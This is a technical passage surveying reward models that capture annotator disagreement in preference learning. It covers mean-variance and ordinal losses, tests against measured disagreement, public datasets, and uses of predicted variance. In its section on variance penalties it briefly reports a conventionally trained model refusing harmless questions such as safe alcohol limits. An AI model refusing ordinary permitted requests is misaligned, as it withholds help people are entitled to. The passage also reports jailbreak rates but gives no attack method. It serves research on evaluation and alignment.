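Zhang and colleagues changed the loss to use strength labels. Their mean-variance model treats the difference between two rewards as normally distributed and divides its range at fixed points. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training matches the predicted probabilities of these labels to the shares of annotators who chose them.

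This is the graded comparison model, so if the cut-offs are constant, the labels determine the pair dispersion even with only two responses per prompt. Dividing that dispersion between the two responses still depends on features shared between prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also allow the two rewards to be correlated, since annotators tend to judge similar responses alike. They set the correlation to the share of annotators who reported a tie, multiplied by a constant of 0, 0.5 or 1 that they chose on development data. This can inflate the dispersions of responses that annotators agree about. For example, if half the annotators report a tie and the rest split evenly, the pair dispersion is 0.74. Assuming the two rewards are equally dispersed, each has a dispersion of 0.52 if they are independent, but 0.74 if the constant is 1, which makes the assumed correlation 0.5.

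*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) derives losses for graded labels from ordinal regression, which uses the same kind of cut-offs. In standard ordinal regression, the noise around the score has the same size everywhere, so graded labels improve the estimated margins but give no information about unequal dispersions.

Ratings of single responses require fewer assumptions than paired comparisons. Zhang and colleagues trained a second model on HelpSteer2 to predict what share of annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. The individual ratings determine these shares directly, without assuming a normal distribution. Calculating an average and a spread from the shares still requires assuming that the step from one rating to the next means the same thing on every prompt.

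The ordinal model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* has a variant that also uses absolute labels. It trains on responses labeled good, normal or bad, and moves their probability towards scores of 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3. For general data, an AI system assigned these labels, with simple manual corrections. The boundaries between the score ranges could serve as two anchors, but each response has only one label, which cannot record disagreement. The labels that Fang and colleagues generated have the same limitation.

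### Do the predictions match measured disagreement?

In the most direct test, Zhang and colleagues held out 500 pairs from each of two datasets and checked whether a reward model could find the pairs on which some annotators significantly preferred one response and some the other. These contested pairs made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher contestedness score than a randomly chosen pair from the rest. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5.

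| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on all votes | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter model with one score per response | 0.400 | – |
| Mean and variance, trained on choices only | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on strength labels | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

Individual ratings did best, followed by strength labels and then choices alone, which fits the theory. The model trained on choices alone was also poor at predicting which response annotators preferred, with 53% accuracy on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2. The model trained on strength labels reached 66% and 68%.

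The scores are modest, though, and each has a standard error of roughly 0.04 because the MultiPref test set has only about 55 contested pairs. For the single-score models, Zhang and colleagues treated a small reward gap as the sign of a contested pair. Nemotron's AUROC under this rule is below 0.5, so the opposite rule works better for it. Treating a large gap as the sign would give it an AUROC of 0.600, close to the best distributional model's 0.615. This is probably because pairs that annotators agree are tied have small gaps. Nemotron's average gap was 3.5 on those pairs and 7.3 on pairs with a clear, agreed winner.

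The test also doesn't isolate the variances. For the mean-variance models, the score combines the predicted margin with the two dispersions, using a weight tuned on development data. Zhang and colleagues report no result for the dispersions alone.

Part of the shortfall comes from having so few annotators. Suppose 15% of pairs were like C against A and the rest were like B against A, with the cut-offs used earlier for "much better". If four annotators judged each pair, about 11% of pairs would have strong preferences on both sides, as in MultiPref. But this group would include some B pairs and miss most of the C pairs, because their four annotators did not include both camps. A model that perfectly identified the C pairs would therefore score only about 0.73.

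Other tests are less direct. Sun and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses. They reversed a growing share of the training labels and found that the overlap was highest when half the labels were reversed. But reversed labels also shrink the fitted margins, which increases the overlap even if every dispersion stays the same. A model with one fixed dispersion would therefore show the same peak.

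*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports a calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right. It grouped the scores into bad, normal and good, and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The error fell from 26.7% for the original language model to 10.6% after training on preferences and 5.2% with the quality labels. This measure is useful for deciding when to trust a verdict, but the test assigns each response one correct category, so it has no correct answer for a response that divides annotators.

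### Disagreement or too little data?

A reward model's score for a response can be uncertain because annotators disagree (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the training data contain too few similar examples (epistemic uncertainty). More data reduces only the epistemic uncertainty. With four votes, the standard error of a 64% share is 24 percentage points. With 10,000 votes it is about half a point, but C's dispersion is still 3. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method is meant to measure hidden context, not uncertainty from limited data.

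Developers usually measure lack of data with an ensemble. They train several reward models on the same data with different random starting values and take the standard deviation of the models' rewards. With enough votes on C against A, every Bradley–Terry model in the ensemble learns the same gap of 0.58, so the standard deviation is near zero even though the annotators disagree. On a type of text that none of the models has seen, the rewards may differ widely even if people would agree about it.

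Sun and colleagues found that the spread among five Bradley–Terry models did not track the share of reversed labels, and presented this as a weakness. One would expect this result from a measure of model uncertainty, because all five models learn from the same noisy labels. Sun and colleagues' own measure rose with label noise and also on unfamiliar material, including legal questions and text in Chinese and Japanese. It can therefore serve as a broad warning signal, but a developer cannot tell from a high value whether to collect more data or to ask which users want what.

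Halpern and colleagues instead use ensembles to represent disagreement. They want the share of reward models that score one response above another to match the share of annotators who prefer it, which they call pairwise calibration. They train the first model on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining errors, adjusting each model's weight in the ensemble as they go. In theory, the number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. However, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with every vote share known.

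In tests on four datasets, an ensemble of two to four models was enough to beat the best possible single reward function that picks a definite winner for every pair. Such a function has a squared error of 0.36², or 0.13, on a pair where annotators split 64–36. A Bradley–Terry model that predicts 64% has no error on that pair. The ensemble's advantage is therefore in representing consistent points of view, each of which a developer can use to train a separate language model, rather than in predicting votes better.

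Halpern and colleagues do not estimate dispersions, and they state that infinitely many mixtures of annotators fit the same vote shares. They assume that each annotator has a fixed preference on every pair. In a calibrated ensemble, 64% of the models would prefer B to A, and 64% would prefer C to A. But if every annotator actually chose B over A at random 64% of the time, 36% of the ensemble would still represent people who firmly prefer A.

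### One pool for all outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues avoid the problem of separate units because all 500 of their outcomes belong to one pool, which needs only one origin and one unit. That leaves 998 unknowns, far fewer than the number of possible pairs, and the averages differ widely. The design can therefore identify the variances if the latent values are independent and normal, and if the comparisons connect the pool and pair each outcome with enough others. In practice, the adaptive choice of pairs and the hidden trend in dispersion make the estimates less reliable.

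All the answers here come from one language model, so the variances mean something different. This is Thurstone's Case I, with the language model as the single observer. If each question starts a new conversation, the language model has no access to its earlier answers, so repeats are independent. A large dispersion then reflects the language model's own inconsistency, including sensitivity to wording, rather than disagreement between people. Some of this inconsistency can look like indifference. For example, if a language model always picks the first option and each pair is shown in both orders, its answers will split evenly and the fitted averages will be equal.

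Mazeika and colleagues mainly ask whether the choices fit a consistent utility function, and the averages matter most for that. Anyone who wants to interpret the dispersions could fit the model separately to two halves of the comparisons and check whether the same outcomes have large dispersions in both.

### What public datasets record

The table lists the features that determine what can be identified from each dataset. The HelpSteer2 row covers the individual annotations that Zhang and colleagues released, including those that the original filtering removed.

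| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Judgments per pair | Annotator identifiers | Repeats by one person | Ties or strength | Absolute ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | 1 | No | No | No | No |
| MultiPref | About two pairs | 4 | Yes | No | Both | No |
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | 3–5 | Within a pair | No | From rating gaps | Five points |
| HelpSteer3 | 2 | 3 or more | No | No | Both | No |
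| PersonalLLM | 8 | 10, from reward models | Yes | Not needed | From score gaps | Model scores |
| PRISM | Up to 4 at a time | Usually 1 | Yes | No | From rating gaps | 0–100 |

HH-RLHF can show how the probability of a choice varies with the text. It has no repeated votes on the same pair, so even a pair's vote share can only be estimated with a model that pools similar examples.

MultiPref and HelpSteer3 have preference-strength labels, which identify a pair's margin and dispersion in units of the cut-off. Neither dataset has enough responses per prompt to attribute the dispersion to a particular response. MultiPref also records who made each judgment, and Zhang and colleagues report an average of 225 examples per annotator, which is enough to find tastes that recur across prompts, such as a preference for short answers.

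HelpSteer2 comes closest to meeting the two-anchor conditions, because several people rated each response separately. Each annotator rated both responses in a pair, so the ratings also identify the correlation between the two responses' values, provided that everyone used the scale the same way. With only three to five ratings per response, the estimated dispersion for a single response would have a standard error of about a third to a half of the true dispersion, even with normal values and no rounding. The data are therefore better suited to training a network on thousands of responses.

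PersonalLLM has the most complete design. Halpern and colleagues count 263,256 pairs for 9,402 prompts, or 28 per prompt, which covers every pairing of eight responses. The same ten reward models score every response, so once the scores are on a common scale, researchers can calculate their averages, dispersions and correlations directly. These statistics describe disagreement between reward models rather than people, but having them makes the dataset a good test for new methods. A researcher could hide the scores, train only on the votes and check the predicted dispersions against the real ones, which none of the tests described here did.

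In PRISM, many people each rated several responses, and identifiers link each person's ratings, so the data can show how tastes differ between people. But participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely rated the same response. Estimating how much ratings of a response would vary across people therefore requires a model that predicts how others would have rated it.

More annotators per pair would improve precision. Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of judgments about summaries, averages 7.6 annotators per pair in the version that Halpern and colleagues used. Its annotators also disagree less than MultiPref's, with an average majority of 84%.

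None of the human datasets in the table has the same person answer the same question twice. Saravanan and colleagues' theorem therefore implies that these datasets cannot determine the persistent disagreement on a pair. MultiPref's tie option can at most set an upper limit on it.

### What developers do with the variance

The width of a response's reward distribution is most often used as a penalty. Siththaranjan and colleagues score each response by the first percentile of its reward distribution instead of the average, so a response with a wide distribution scores lower. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one, and helpfulness is its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

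| Model trained on all HH-RLHF labels | Score | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | First percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | First percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The penalty clearly helped, which suggests that the network learned something about helpful but harmful responses through shared features. But the same rule may not work on an arbitrary pair. Suppose C wins 64% of votes against A. If C has a margin of 0.51 and a dispersion of 1, its first percentile is −1.82, above A's −2.33. If C has a margin of 1.13 and a dispersion of 3, its first percentile is −5.85. The rule ranks C above A in the first case and below A in the second, even though the votes are the same.

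Sun and colleagues subtract their overlap measure from the reward while training a language model. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the best version of the resulting model won 54.7% of comparisons with GPT-4o's answers. Bradley–Terry training reached 49.1%, and three ways of using a five-model ensemble reached between 47.0% and 50.3%. Performance with the penalty improved until step 960, while with Bradley–Terry it peaked at step 640. In two examples, the Bradley–Terry version refused harmless questions, such as how much alcohol one can drink per day, and the penalized version answered them.

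This gain doesn't show that the penalty steers training away from contested responses. The average overlap of A, B and C with the other two is 0.86, 0.87 and 0.76, so C counts as the least uncertain by this measure, because its wide distribution differs in shape from the other two and overlaps less with them. Whether a wider distribution lowers the overlap depends on the other responses in the pool. If a response is of average quality and the others all have a dispersion of 1, raising its dispersion from 1 to 3 lowers its overlap when the standard deviation of the others' averages is below 2, and raises it when that standard deviation is above 2. The pool also contains responses to different prompts, and the votes don't determine the origin or unit of each prompt's reward scale.

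Penalizing the dispersion itself worked less well in the same experiment. Sun and colleagues explain that a wide distribution far from all the others is not really uncertain. Another possible reason is that a dispersion of 2 may not mean the same thing on different prompts.

Even when the variance is correct, penalizing it may not be a good idea. If the variance comes from too little data, the reward may be wrong and caution makes sense. If it comes from lasting differences in taste, a penalty gives everyone the less divisive answer. With a penalty of more than 0.31 per unit of dispersion, a developer would serve B instead of C, although C has the higher average. Serving B may be right for medical advice but wrong for poetry.

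Zhang and colleagues used predicted disagreement to clean up WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to real user requests. They used a rating model trained on individual human ratings to predict how likely each answer was to receive a 1 and how likely it was to receive a 5. They multiplied the two probabilities and ranked the prompts by the average product over answers from five language models. Among the 50 prompts with the most predicted disagreement, 21 had some answers that complied and others that refused, and 8 had an unclear request. The judge preferred the complying answer in all 21 cases. In six of the unclear cases, one language model had asked the user for clarification, and that answer lost five times.

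The ranking evidently finds prompts on which a single verdict is questionable, but it probably misses others. It multiplies the probabilities of the two extreme ratings, which favors answers that some people reject outright. A reader who finds an answer too long may take off only a point or two, so the ranking may miss disagreement over verbosity, which plays a part in 44% of the contested HelpSteer2 pairs that Zhang and colleagues classified. Disputes about whether to comply account for only 4% of those pairs.
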